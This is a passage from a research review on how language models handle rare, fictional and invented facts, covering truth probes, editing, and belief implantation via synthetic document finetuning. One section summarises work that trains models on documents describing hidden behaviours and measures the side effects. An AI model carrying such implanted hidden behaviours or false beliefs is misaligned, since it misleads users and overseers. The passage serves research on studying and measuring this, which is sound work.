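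The two sets also differ in other ways. The real updates are all about who holds a position, and each question depends on only one edit. The counterfactual set covers more relations, and a question can depend on several edits. The study directly compares editors on both kinds of update, but because of these differences it can't isolate the effect of an update being real.

Real updates also have causes, which Li and colleagues suggest is another advantage. To test the effect of a cause, they made unedited models begin an answer with a counterfactual claim and then continue. Qwen-2.5 then contradicted the claim in 95.6% of cases, but in only 6.6% when they first gave it a made-up news article explaining how the old answer had stopped being true. CODE uses such articles in training so that the edited model answers as if it had read the article, even when it isn't given one.

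The articles were fictional, so truth can't explain the improvement. In one, a diplomatic agreement leads to the Eiffel Tower being taken apart and moved to Rome. Real updates usually come with news reports that explain the change, while most counterfactual benchmarks give only the new answer. Some of the apparent advantage of real updates may therefore come from these explanations, which researchers can also write for false claims.

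## Rare facts that are real

A model had a chance to learn a rare fact, unlike a post-cutoff fact. If it can't correctly explain how the asteroid 2309 Mr. Spock got its name, it may never have stored the fact, or it may have stored it and failed to retrieve it. A model that stored nothing has no belief about the asteroid to measure.

### What makes a fact rare

Researchers often define a fact's rarity by the number of relevant documents in the training data. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) counts a document as relevant to a question if it mentions both the question's subject and its answer. For a question about where Dante was born, the relevant documents are those that mention both Dante and Florence. Many documents counted this way don't state the fact. When the researchers read one relevant document for each of 300 questions,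 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained some of it. A fact with ten relevant documents may therefore have only three or four that state it.

Counts of relevant documents agree across corpora much better than Nik Khah's counts of exact sentences did. Their rank correlations across five corpora ranged from 0.87 to 0.97. Most of the questions concerned facts with at least 100 relevant documents, though, so the agreement may be weaker for the rarest facts.

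A rare fact may have a famous subject, so counting documents about the subject is not enough to tell whether the fact is rare. Kandpal and colleagues found that when a question's subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents mentioning just one of them no longer predicted whether a model would answer correctly.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) shows how much less often a claim can appear than its subject does. Some questions ask for the name of an institution or place, and others ask when it was founded or opened. The table gives the average share of models that answered correctly, with prominence measured by links to different language editions of Wikipedia.

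| Language editions | Questions | Name | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 126 | 30% | 26% |
| 6–15 | 127 | 61% | 53% |
| 16 or more | 39 | 73% | 47% |

People mention a famous bridge thousands of times but rarely say when it opened. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because the top group is small and the name and year questions aren't all about the same entities.

Li also asked models about computer scientists and found, after controlling for citations, that they recognised 22.6% of those with common East Asian names and 44.6% of those with unusual names. A search for a common name finds many documents about other people, so it can make a rare subject look well covered.

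Even the order of the names in a sentence can affect whether a model recognises a fact. He, He and colleagues (2025), in *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, counted names in the training data of OLMo models and tested relations that hold in both directions, such as being siblings. OLMo2-13B agreed that Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul Maradona, but not that Raul Maradona has a sibling named Diego Maradona. Overall, the models recognised a fact more often when the famous name came first. The test counts a "yes" as recognition, so a tendency to agree with any sentence that opens with a famous name could produce the same pattern. Researchers could check for this by also testing the models on matched false statements.

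### Recall rises with frequency

Kandpal and colleagues used TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, to test models whose training data was public. BLOOM-176B correctly answered about 25% of the questions that had around ten relevant documents in its training data, and more than 55% of those that had around 10,000. On average, accuracy rose by at least ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in relevant documents.

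On a second set of questions, people who could see the necessary background text did best on the ones with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts aren't inherently harder. To test directly whether the number of relevant documents affects accuracy, the researchers took questions at each level of frequency, deleted all their relevant documents from a corpus, and trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on what remained. It did much worse than a model trained on the full corpus on questions that had lost many documents, but both models did about equally badly on questions that had lost few.

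*When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) introduced PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions that researchers still use to study rare facts. It covers 16 relations from Wikidata, such as a film's director, and measures a subject's popularity by its monthly Wikipedia page views. On the 4,000 least popular questions, a 6-billion-parameter model got 15% right and the much larger GPT-3 got 19%. Larger models did better mainly on questions about popular subjects.

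Some of those correct answers were guesses. For questions about which country something is in, accuracy was high and didn't rise with popularity, probably because names give clues. A model can also score well on questions about colour by often answering "red". A correct answer about a rare fact is therefore weak evidence of knowledge when there are few plausible answers.

Later measurements show the same trend:

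- *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* found a correlation of 0.93 between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability that OLMo recalled it.
- *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) scored the accuracy of longer texts about chosen entities. GPT-5 scored between 0.74 and 0.88 on popular entities and between 0.50 and 0.63 on rare ones.
- *Beyond Questions* (2026) measured how many of an entity's facts a model could produce. GPT-5.4 produced 24% for the least popular group and 39% for the most popular, while the share of its statements that were correct stayed between 75% and 79%. Llama 4 Scout produced only 6% to 8% for every group.

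Li's test has seven levels of difficulty. GPT-5.5 answered 67.4% of the questions correctly at the sixth level, and the best models scored between 22% and 28% at the seventh. These figures don't measure how steeply recall falls with rarity, because Li assigned questions to levels according to which of six reference models could answer them. Li also gives a refusal the same score as a wrong answer. Some newer Claude models scored lower than their predecessors while refusing more often, so part of their decline is probably due to more frequent refusals rather than lost knowledge.

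### Facts that are stored but not retrieved

A model may answer a question wrongly even when it has stored the fact. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested storage and retrieval separately for 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave the model the article's text up to the answer and asked it either to continue the text or to answer a question about what came next. To test retrieval, they asked four questions without that text. In two, they asked for the answer, as in "Where did Oasis play their first gig?", and in the other two they gave the answer and asked for the subject.

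The model answered each item eight times. A fact counted as stored if most of the model's gradable answers to either storage item were right, and as known only if most were right for each of the four questions. The model had to answer the storage items without reasoning first, so that it couldn't work the fact out from other knowledge.

This experiment directly compares rare and popular facts within each model. For Gemini 3 Pro, with popularity measured by page views:

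| | Least popular fifth | Most popular fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Known without reasoning, if stored | 63.3% | 84.6% |

The strongest models usually store rare facts from Wikipedia, but these facts are harder to retrieve. Small models more often fail to store them at all. In the Gemma 3 family, the 1-billion-parameter model failed to store 85% of all facts, compared with 23% for the 27-billion-parameter model.

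Reasoning before answering raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 points on rare facts and 11.3 points on popular ones. In models built for reasoning, it recovered 40% to 65% of facts that were stored but not known, and no more than about 20% of those that were not stored. If a model answers a question correctly only after reasoning, that suggests the fact was stored, unless the model could have deduced the answer.

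A model may pass the storage test by guessing, because about a hundred words of an article may narrow down the answer enough for a good guess, and a stronger model guesses better. The researchers chose facts that they judged hard to guess, but running the same test on articles about events after the model's cutoff would be a useful further control, since any success there would have to come from guessing. The results also cover only facts in Wikipedia, which training corpora often include in several copies, whereas many rare facts appear only on obscure web pages.

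#### What a model says instead

The wrong answers also differ between rare and common facts. For cases where a model gave a wrong answer at least 95% probability, *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) checked where the model ranked the first token of the right answer among all possible tokens. The median rank was 5 or 6 for the mostly common facts in TriviaQA. For PopQA, it was 16 in a Qwen model and 42 in Mistral-7B, where about a third of the right answers fell outside the top 100. A low rank could mean either that the model lacks the fact or that the question failed to retrieve it.

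Models may also replace a rare answer with a famous one. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) found that 40% to 70% of wrong answers named an entity more popular than the correct one. But when the correct answer is obscure, most alternatives are more popular, so random guesses would often produce the same pattern. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) had models choose between two scientists and found fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous, so fame alone doesn't explain these mistakes.

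### Familiarity can look like truth

Models represent whether they recognise a name, and a truth probe can pick this up by accident. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and unknown if it got them all wrong. Using sparse autoencoders, they found one feature that was active almost only on known names and another that was active almost only on unknown ones. The first responds to "Michael Jordan" and the second to "Michael Joordan".

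Strengthening the unknown-entity feature in the smaller model made it refuse almost every question about unknown entities, while strengthening the known-entity feature made it invent facts about a player who doesn't exist.

The features can't be detecting whether a claim is true, because the researchers read them at the last token of the name. This type of model processes text from left to right, so nothing later in the sentence can affect them. "LeBron James was born in 1984" and "LeBron James was born in 1950" therefore produce identical activations at that point.

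A model can also recognise a name but get facts about it wrong. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,200 real Polish people and places and 240 invented ones. Classifiers trained on the activations could separate real names from invented ones in every model family. But Bielik-11B, a model built for Polish, answered correctly only 6% of the time for the least popular tenth of real entities, compared with 68% for the most popular tenth. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) similarly concludes that models recognise an entity long before they have reliable facts about it.

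#### How a probe confuses the two

A truth probe can end up measuring familiarity. Suppose a model's activation for a statement has two entries. The first is 1 if the statement is true and −1 if it's false, and the second is 1 if the subject is familiar and −1 if it isn't. A researcher trains a difference-of-means probe on true statements about famous cities, all at (1, 1), and false statements about obscure ones, all at (−1, −1). The direction from false to true is θ = (2, 2), and the overall average is (0, 0).

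A true statement about an obscure city has activation (1, −1). Its sum is 2 − 2 = 0, and σ(0) = 0.5, so the probe's output favors neither true nor false, even though the activation perfectly encodes that the statement is true. A false statement about a famous city, at (−1, 1), also scores 0.5.

If the training set has equal numbers of all four combinations, the averages become (1, 0) for true statements and (−1, 0) for false ones. Then θ = (2, 0), and the rare truth scores σ(2), or about 0.88. Researchers can therefore remove this error by using familiar and unfamiliar subjects equally often in both true and false training statements.

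The confusion also occurs in real models. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, divided wrong answers by how much they depended on the model's information about the subject. The answer "Barack Obama was born in Chicago" depends heavily on that information, since the training text often links Obama with Chicago, while a guess about the birthplace of someone the model has never encountered hardly depends on it. The researchers measured this dependence by blocking the model's attention to the subject and recording how much its prediction changed.

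In Llama 3 8B, existing methods for detecting wrong answers separated uninformed guesses from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93. For errors like the one about Obama, the AUROC was only 0.48 to 0.69. Uninformed guesses made up 84% of all errors, so a method that detected only missing knowledge would seem to be good at detecting falsehood. Among the least popular subjects, 94% of answers were uninformed guesses and 5% were correct.

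#### What a probe does with a rare truth

These experiments score answers or names. They don't measure how a truth probe's score for a true statement changes with the statement's frequency, so they give only indirect evidence about rare truths. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* describes the truth signal in activations as agreement with most of the training examples, and as generally robust for frequent, simple facts. A rare fact has fewer training examples for a statement to agree with.

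*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* gives an example of facts that a model knows but that a linear description captures poorly. OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, but a linear description of that relation passed the paper's causal test only 44% of the time. The stars and their constellations appeared together in the pretraining data about 21 times on average. A truth probe looks for a different linear pattern, but it could similarly miss a rare fact that the model knows.

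Adding a third category doesn't necessarily help. Dies and colleagues use a probe with separate directions for true, false and neither. Many of the "neither" examples contain made-up names, so a probe could learn to put any unfamiliar name in that category. When they told models to treat fictional or invented statements as true, the models stopped accepting some true statements. Obscure concepts and technical terms were common among those statements in an exploratory analysis.

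A rare true statement could score as true because it sounds plausible, as false because its subject is unfamiliar to the model, or somewhere in between. None of these scores alone would show whether the model had stored the fact.

### When a rare truth scores 0.5

Suppose a truth probe gives the statement about the asteroid Mr. Spock a score of 0.5, the dividing line between true and false. Most likely, the model lacks the fact, the model stored it weakly, or the probe fails on statements like this one.

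The storage test is the best place to start. The researcher takes a passage about how the asteroid got its name, cuts it off just before "cat", and has the model continue it eight times. The model might guess "cat" from the passage alone, so the researcher repeats the test with a made-up asteroid name. If the model writes "cat" seven times for the real asteroid and six times for the made-up one, it was guessing from the passage. If it writes "cat" seven times for the real asteroid but only once for the made-up one, it has connected the real name with a cat.

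Next, the researcher asks the model the question directly, with and without reasoning. Finally, the researcher retrains the probe on a balanced set of familiar and unfamiliar subjects and checks it on well-known facts phrased the same way, such as how the planet Mars got its name.

| Explanation | Continues the passage correctly | Answers directly | Probe checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | No more often than with a made-up name | Only by guessing | Works on well-known facts; this statement stays near 0.5 |
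| Weakly stored | Much more often than with a made-up name | Seldom, but more often after reasoning | Works on well-known facts; this score may vary with wording |
| Probe failure | Much more often than with a made-up name | Reliably | Fails on well-known facts in this wording, or changes its score after retraining |

Behavioural tests provide most of the evidence for why a probe gives a rare fact a score of 0.5. When a model reliably answers that the asteroid is named after a cat, that score reflects a problem with the probe. The probe may also fail on a fact that the model barely stored, in which case both the probe and the model's weak knowledge are problems. Eight continuations are too few to settle a close case, so using several passages would be better.

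### Teaching a model facts it doesn't know

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, studied what happens when finetuning data includes true facts the model doesn't know. They first tested PaLM 2-S on each question with ten different prompts, taking its most likely answer and 16 sampled answers each time. They labelled a fact unknown if none of these answers was right and highly known if the most likely answer was right with every prompt, with two categories in between. About 36% of their facts were unknown.

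They then finetuned the model on sets of questions and answers with different shares of unknown facts. It learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. As it learned them, it also did worse on separate test questions, which the researchers use as a measure of hallucination. A simple formula fitted the results well (R² = 0.86):

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned so far, and U is the corresponding share for unknown facts. Suppose half the set is known and half unknown. When the model has learned only the known half, the formula predicts an accuracy of 36.9 + 3.65, or about 40.6%. When it has learned the unknown half too, the predicted accuracy falls to about 36.4%.

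The damage came mostly from long training. A model trained only on unknown facts still answered 95.6% of highly known test questions correctly when training stopped at the best point. After 50 passes through the data, it answered only 55.8% correctly. A model trained on highly known facts instead answered 98.4% correctly after 50 passes.

A later study, *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), found the same pattern. Accuracy on held-out questions peaked at 93% and fell by about 15 points as the model learned new facts. Accuracy stayed stable when finetuning left out the new facts, so finetuning alone didn't cause the drop.

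These experiments compare known with unknown truths but include no false statements, so they don't show whether an unfamiliar truth does less damage than an unfamiliar falsehood. Gekhman and colleagues considered using made-up facts as the new knowledge but decided against it because such facts might behave differently. They also labeled facts "unknown" based on the model's answers rather than its training data, so the model could have stored some of these facts but been unable to retrieve them. They trained on short questions and answers, whereas SDF uses long documents, which Slocum and colleagues mixed with ordinary web pages. The side effects of SDF could be milder, but researchers who use it on obscure subjects should check whether the model has lost unrelated knowledge.

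#### Editing rare subjects

It's less clear how popularity affects methods that edit weights directly. CounterFact's scores average over famous and obscure subjects, which hides any difference. Rare subjects may be easier to edit because they have fewer established facts to conflict with the edit. But they may also be harder, because ROME and AlphaEdit use the model's representation of the subject as the key to the new fact, and that representation may be weaker for a rare subject. Cheang and colleagues found that when Llama 3 8B made uninformed guesses, mostly about less popular subjects, its representations of those subjects were up to about 5% smaller than for correct answers. Researchers could test for an effect by grouping subjects by the number of relevant documents in the training data, making the same types of edit in each group and comparing the results.

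### Context has more influence on weak knowledge

A model with little information about a subject has good reason to rely on the prompt. Suppose it gives a rare truth a probability of 0.5 and a well-known truth 0.999, then reads a passage against each that is ten times more likely to appear if the statement is false. By Bayes' rule, the first probability should drop to 0.09 and the second only to 0.99. Dropping a rare truth after one challenge can therefore be sensible, and it doesn't mean that the model handles true beliefs badly.

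The PopQA experiments are consistent with this. Adding a relevant Wikipedia passage to the prompt helped most on unpopular subjects, where models also had more room to improve because their accuracy started lower. On the 4,000 least popular questions, a model with 2.7 billion parameters that was given passages beat GPT-3 without them. On popular subjects, misleading passages sometimes lowered the accuracy of large models, so familiarity with a subject doesn't fully protect a model from bad context.

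Dies and colleagues found that unfamiliar statements disrupt more of a model's beliefs, but they varied the familiarity of the context, not of the facts being tested. A direct test of the effect of a fact's rarity would pair each rare truth with a common one of the same form, give the model equally convincing false passages about both, and record how much the probability it assigns to each fact changes.

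### A separate kind or the low end of a scale?

The strongest reason to treat rarity as a matter of degree is Kandpal and colleagues' retraining experiment. They deleted documents from the training data, and the retrained model failed to recall most of the facts it would otherwise have recalled, though the facts themselves were unchanged. The smooth relationship between frequency and recall in OLMo also supports this view. It emerges early in training, when even facts that will later be common have appeared only a few times.

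The argument for treating rare facts as a separate kind is that some of what happens inside a model looks more like a switch than a gradual change. Ferrando and colleagues' features are active on some names and almost never on others, and they can change a confident answer into a refusal. Also, in the strongest models, rare facts are nearly as likely to be stored as popular ones but much less likely to be retrieved.

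However, familiarity scores seem to separate real names from invented ones more sharply than common names from rare ones. Brzezinka found that the scores rose with popularity in the models adapted to Polish, with average correlations between 0.28 and 0.57. In the Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 models, the correlation was at most 0.11, although their scores still separated real names from invented ones. Further training on Polish text raised the correlation from 0.10 to 0.28 in one model and from 0.19 to 0.36 in another, so how closely the scores track popularity depends on the model's training data.

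On balance, it's better to count how often a fact's subject and the claim itself each appear in the training data than to label the fact "rare". These counts also matter when comparing rare truths with implanted falsehoods. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents for each false claim, whereas most TriviaQA facts have between 100 and 100,000 relevant documents, many of which don't state the fact. An implanted falsehood is therefore common by this measure, and if it survives a challenge that a rare truth doesn't, the number of documents may be the reason.

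## Fictional facts and invented ones

Training text contains far more about Sherlock Holmes than about most real detectives, so a model that gets Holmes wrong probably doesn't lack information. With known fiction, it is hard to decide which answer is right. "Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street" is true in Arthur Conan Doyle's stories, but no such man ever lived there. Invented facts aren't true even in a story. For example, nobody had written about the city of Norminsk before researchers generated its name.

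Researchers often call both fictional and invented facts "fictional". Kirchenbauer and colleagues use the word for the made-up events in FictionalQA, although no novel or film contains them. Sutradhar and Roger use it for both Hogwarts and "orrenite", a mineral they made up, though they score the two kinds separately. The distinction matters because a model can learn from its training text that Hogwarts is fictional, whereas its only evidence about orrenite is that the name is unfamiliar.

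### Truth in a story

In an influential account of such statements, "Truth in Fiction" (1978), the philosopher David Lewis treated "Holmes lives in Baker Street" as short for "In the Sherlock Holmes stories, Holmes lives in Baker Street". The longer sentence is true, so a researcher can use it as a test fact like any other.

Lewis also explained how to decide whether a claim is true in a story when no text states it. He considered the possible worlds in which someone tells the story as known fact. The claim is true in the story if at least one of these worlds where it holds is more like ours than every one where it doesn't. For example, Lewis argued that Holmes lives nearer to Paddington Station than to Waterloo Station. Conan Doyle never wrote this, but it's true of the real Baker Street, and a world with a rearranged London would differ from ours in a way the stories don't require.

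This rule has an awkward result for "The Adventure of the Speckled Band", in which Holmes concludes that a viper climbed down a bell rope and killed its victim. Real vipers of that species can't climb ropes, so by Lewis's rule Holmes may have got the case wrong. Lewis offered a second version, which compares the imagined worlds with the world as the author's community believed it to be. The two versions can give opposite labels to the same statement about the snake. Some questions have no answer under either version, such as the blood type of Inspector Lestrade, another character in the Holmes stories. A test set avoids these problems if it keeps to claims that the story plainly states, such as that Hogwarts has four houses.

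### Names that refer to nothing

Without the words "in the stories", the right label depends on an old dispute about names that refer to nothing. In "On Denoting" (1905), Bertrand Russell argued that a sentence such as "The present king of France is bald" is false. It claims that exactly one person is now king of France and that this person is bald, and the first part is wrong. Russell treated ordinary names as descriptions in disguise. If H(x) means that x fits the description of Holmes and B(x) means that x lives in Baker Street, the Holmes sentence becomes:

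∃x (H(x) ∧ ∀y (H(y) → y = x) ∧ B(x))

On this reading, the sentence means that exactly one thing fits the description and that it lives in Baker Street. Nothing fits the description, so the sentence is false. P. F. Strawson replied in "On Referring" (1950) that a speaker who mentions the king of France takes his existence for granted and doesn't assert it. If there is no king, the question of whether the sentence is true or false doesn't arise. If the same holds for names, the Holmes sentence is neither true nor false.

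The choice matters even more when a sentence contains "not", as half of the sentences in some probe training sets do. On Russell's view, "Holmes does not live in Baker Street" is true if it means that no unique Holmes lives there, and false if it means that Holmes exists and lives somewhere else.

| Statement | Judged within its story | Russell | Strawson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holmes lives in Baker Street | True | False | Neither |
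| Holmes does not live in Baker Street | False | True or false, depending on the reading | Neither |
| Norminsk is in Jamoates | No story to judge by | False | Neither |
| Norminsk is not in Jamoates | No story to judge by | True or false, depending on the reading | Neither |

These differences affect a large share of real training data. Of the 8,912 city statements that Dies and colleagues use, 3,412 (38%) concern fictional or invented places. Dies and colleagues label all 3,412 as neither true nor false. If they had followed Russell and read "not" as denying the whole sentence, they would have labelled the 1,706 statements containing "not" true and the other 1,706 false.

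### How the labels change a truth probe

A small example shows how the labels affect a probe. Suppose an activation has two entries. The first is 1 if the statement agrees with most texts and −1 if it conflicts with them. The second is 1 if the subject is real and −1 if it's fictional. True and false statements about real cities have activations (1, 1) and (−1, 1), while correct and incorrect statements about a story have (1, −1) and (−1, −1). A researcher trains a difference-of-means probe on equal numbers of each kind and applies it to the statement that Holmes lives in Baker Street, whose activation is (1, −1).

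| Treatment of fiction in training | Direction θ | Score for the Holmes statement |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled by what happens in the story | (2, 0) | 0.88 |
| All labelled false | (4/3, 4/3) | 0.50 |
| Left out | (2, 0) | 0.88 |

Labelling all fiction false makes half of the direction measure whether the subject exists. A false statement about a real city, at (−1, 1), then also scores 0.50. Moving the dividing line above 0.50 would correct the classification, but the score would still mix two properties. If fiction is left out, the probe classifies the Holmes statement as true, as it does any statement that agrees with the texts, even though leaving fiction out seems consistent with Strawson's view.

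A three-way probe adds a "neither" category for such statements and gives it its own direction. In the example above, the direction (0, −1) would work, since it gives 1 to anything fictional and −1 to anything real. *Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) introduced a three-way probe called sAwMIL. sAwMIL also uses the activations for every token of a statement, not just the last one. It treats them as a group with a single label, so training has to find which tokens carry the information.

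The weakness of this approach is that "neither" covers several different things, including Bikini Bottom, a well-known fictional place, and Norminsk, which is only a string of letters.

### Effects on other beliefs

In P-StaT (Perturbation Stability of Truth), Dies and colleagues used the three-way probe to compare fiction with invented statements. They tested whether a model keeps its true beliefs when a set of "neither" statements counts as true. They used 21 open models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters.

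The statements cover where cities are, which drugs treat which diseases, and what words mean. The fictional places come from lists of settlements in books, films and games. The fictional words come from Roald Dahl's books and from Dothraki and Na'vi, two languages constructed for the screen. Words from a constructed language are debatable examples of "neither", since a Dothraki word has a meaning in Dothraki.

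The researchers generated names for the invented statements with a program that imitates which letters tend to follow each other in existing names. One set imitates the names in the true and false statements, and the other imitates the fictional names. This similarity makes it less likely that odd spelling alone explains a difference between the fictional and invented statements. The researchers removed any generated name that turned up in databases or web searches.

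#### Answers to questions

In the behavioural test, the researchers put 100 fictional or invented statements in front of a question about a true statement that wasn't among them. The model had to choose whether that statement was true, false, or neither. The retraction rate is the share of true statements that the model accepted without the added context and stopped accepting with it:

retraction rate = true beliefs lost / true beliefs held at the start

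If a model accepts 300 true statements on its own and rejects 150 of them when invented statements come first, the rate is 0.5. The table shows the median across the 21 models.

| Statements placed before the question | City locations | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Invented, names like those in the true and false statements | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Invented, names like fictional ones | 0.53 | 0.67 |
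| Fictional | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Fictional, only those correct about their story | 0.17 | 0.29 |

Invented statements about cities disrupted about twice as many beliefs as fictional ones. The contrast was weaker for medicine, perhaps because fictional drugs are obscure too. To check familiarity, the researchers measured the probability that each model gave to the key names in a statement. For Llama 3.3 70B, the average was 0.182 for fictional places and 0.021 for invented ones. In medicine, it was 0.064 for fictional names and 0.034 for invented ones.

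The last row of the table helps separate the effect of a familiar subject from the effect of a familiar claim. Removing the statements that are wrong about their own story lowered the retraction rate for cities from 0.27 to 0.17, even though the remaining statements are still about fictional places. Getting a story wrong therefore seems to cause some disruption of its own. The comparison isn't exact, because the full fictional set also contains the correct statements.

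None of these figures measures whether the models believe the fiction, because the scored questions are all about real things, such as whether Surat is in India. An answer of "neither true nor false" also counts as a lost belief. After reading a hundred sentences about places that don't exist, a model may be more inclined to answer "neither" without changing its view of where Surat is. Reporting the "false" and "neither" answers separately would show how often this happens.

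#### Scores from the probe

In the version that uses activations, the researchers retrained the probe with the fictional or invented statements labelled as true, then checked which real truths it stopped classifying as true. Median retraction rates stayed below 0.02 for cities, 0.04 for medicine and 0.08 for words. The next table pools all the models and gives lost beliefs as a percentage of all the true statements tested. Its last row is a control in which the researchers labelled as true random numbers with the same averages and spread as real activations.

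| Labelled as true in training | Cities | Medicine | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, names like those in the true and false statements | 0.7 | 2.7 | 4.1 |
| Invented, names like fictional ones | 0.9 | 2.8 | 4.7 |
| Fictional | 2.1 | 1.7 | 4.2 |
| Fictional, only those correct about their story | 1.7 | 1.8 | 4.0 |
| Random numbers | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

For cities, fictional statements disrupted more beliefs than invented ones, the reverse of the behavioural order. Random numbers were about as disruptive as real statements, so these results give little support to the idea that unfamiliar content is especially disruptive.

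The behavioural test also gives the model new text to read, which may change its answers, while the probe test changes only the labels that the researchers give the probe and leaves the model and its activations the same. A lost "belief" in the probe test means that the probe's boundary moved past a true statement. This reflects where the groups of statements lie in the activations more than how firmly the model believes anything.

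The simpler difference-of-means probe performed poorly in this design. When the researchers labelled random numbers as true, it stopped classifying as true 32% of the true statements about cities, 49% of those about medicine and 73% of those about words. Dies and colleagues attribute this to the probe's reliance on each group's average, which shifts when very different data are added. Using this probe without checking it first is therefore risky when the training data include fiction or invented names.

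### Asking whether something is real

Asking a model whether something exists is a more direct way to study fiction. Sutradhar and Roger did this to test whether implanting one false fact damages a model's general ability to tell what is real. They trained 25 copies of Qwen3-8B, each on 10,000 synthetic documents about a different false fact. They compared these copies with the original model and with their single model that accepts facts from a prompt tag.

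The test has 24 pairs for known fiction and 24 for invented entities, each matching an unreal thing with a real one of the same type. Hogwarts goes with Eton College, Princess Peach with Princess Diana, and orrenite with the real mineral olivine. The model completes text such as "Is orrenite real or fictional? It is", and p(e) is the normalised probability of "real" for entity e. From this the researchers calculate a separation score:

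separation = average p(e) for real entities − average p(e) for unreal entities

A score of 1 means that the model tells the two groups apart perfectly, and 0 means that it treats them alike on average.

| Unreal entities | Model | p(e), real | p(e), unreal | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known fiction | Original | 0.994 | 0.002 | 0.992 |
| Known fiction | SDF, mean of 25 | 0.988 | 0.063 | 0.925 |
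| Known fiction | Prompt tag | 0.994 | 0.009 | 0.985 |
| Invented | Original | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
| Invented | SDF, mean of 25 | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |
| Invented | Prompt tag | 0.958 | 0.116 | 0.842 |

SDF reduced separation far more for invented entities than for known fiction. The loss came from the models accepting invented entities, since their confidence in the paired real entities rose slightly. Both results come from the same models and the same question, so they are direct evidence that the two kinds behave differently.

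But the size of the difference depends on the scale. Even large relative changes look small when probabilities are near 0, so it helps to compare odds. For invented entities, the odds of "real" rose by a factor of about 65, from 0.008/0.992 to 0.343/0.657. For known fiction, they rose by a factor of about 34, from 0.002/0.998 to 0.063/0.937. So fiction was affected much more than it appears from the separation scores. Its probability started so low that it was still small after a large change in odds. This calculation uses rounded averages, so it can't replace an analysis of each entity.

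The SDF models seem to have become more willing to accept unfamiliar things in particular. A general preference for the word "real" doesn't fully explain the increase, because if the odds had also risen 65-fold for the real entities in the invented set, their average would have reached about 0.999 instead of 0.963.

The question also suits Hogwarts better than orrenite. Orrenite doesn't appear in any story, so "fictional" is an odd description of it, and the model can't answer that it doesn't know the name. Several thousand minerals exist, and a model may not know them all. The original model's confidence that orrenite is unreal could come from treating every unfamiliar name as unreal, which would also make it reject rare but real minerals. It averaged 0.946 for the real entities in this set, compared with 0.994 in the fiction set, so it may have doubted some of the obscure ones.

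#### Where the test came from

The test comes from Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, which studies the side effects of applying SDF to a finished assistant, which is how most researchers use it. Their alternative, called grafting, applies SDF to the model before its training as an assistant, then adds the resulting change in the weights to the finished model.

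The researchers tried fifteen wordings of the question and kept seven that clearly separated real from unreal things in the unmodified models. Results depended heavily on the wording. Asking whether something was "real or imaginary" separated real from made-up entities by 92.3 percentage points in Qwen3-14B. Having the model complete "In truth, it is" (with the entity's name in place of "it") with either "real" or "not real" gave no separation. The researchers also dropped five entities that an unmodified model misjudged. High scores before training are partly due to this selection, so the test is more useful for measuring how much a model's ability to tell fact from fiction declines than for judging how good that ability was to begin with.

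Nutter and colleagues trained models on documents describing hidden behaviours, such as a tendency to promote animal welfare. Their separations, in percentage points and averaged over four behaviours, were:

| Model | Version | Real minus made-up | Real minus known fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Unmodified | 87.4 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | SDF on the finished assistant | 31.4 | 38.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | Grafting | 69.7 | 63.0 |
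| Llama 3.3 70B | Unmodified | 78.0 | 86.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | SDF on the finished assistant | 22.6 | 50.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Grafting | 66.1 | 81.2 |

Here, ordinary SDF also badly distorted Qwen's beliefs about known fiction, raising the probability it gave to Harry Potter being real from 1% to 55%. Even when a story is well covered in the training data, that doesn't always keep a model from mistaking it for fact.

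The documents may explain why the damage was greater than in the 2026 tests of single false facts. Documents of this kind often mention invented companies, people and AI models as though they exist, which could teach a model to accept unknown names. When Nutter and colleagues instead implanted five false facts in Qwen3-14B, the separation between real and made-up entities fell only from 87.3 to 67.4 points. The studies also differ in their models and training settings, so the documents' content is a likely but unproven cause.

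Training choices also matter. Putting a short fixed tag in front of every document, as Slocum and colleagues do, cut the average probability assigned to known fiction being real from 51.7% to 25.7%, and the figure for made-up entities from 58.8% to 27.7%. It also weakened the behaviour the documents were meant to teach. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on the documents before its assistant training, and its belief in made-up entities was only 5 points above a control model's. A study of implanted beliefs that applies SDF to a finished assistant may therefore be measuring some damage that the same documents wouldn't cause earlier in training.

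#### A disagreement with the truth probe

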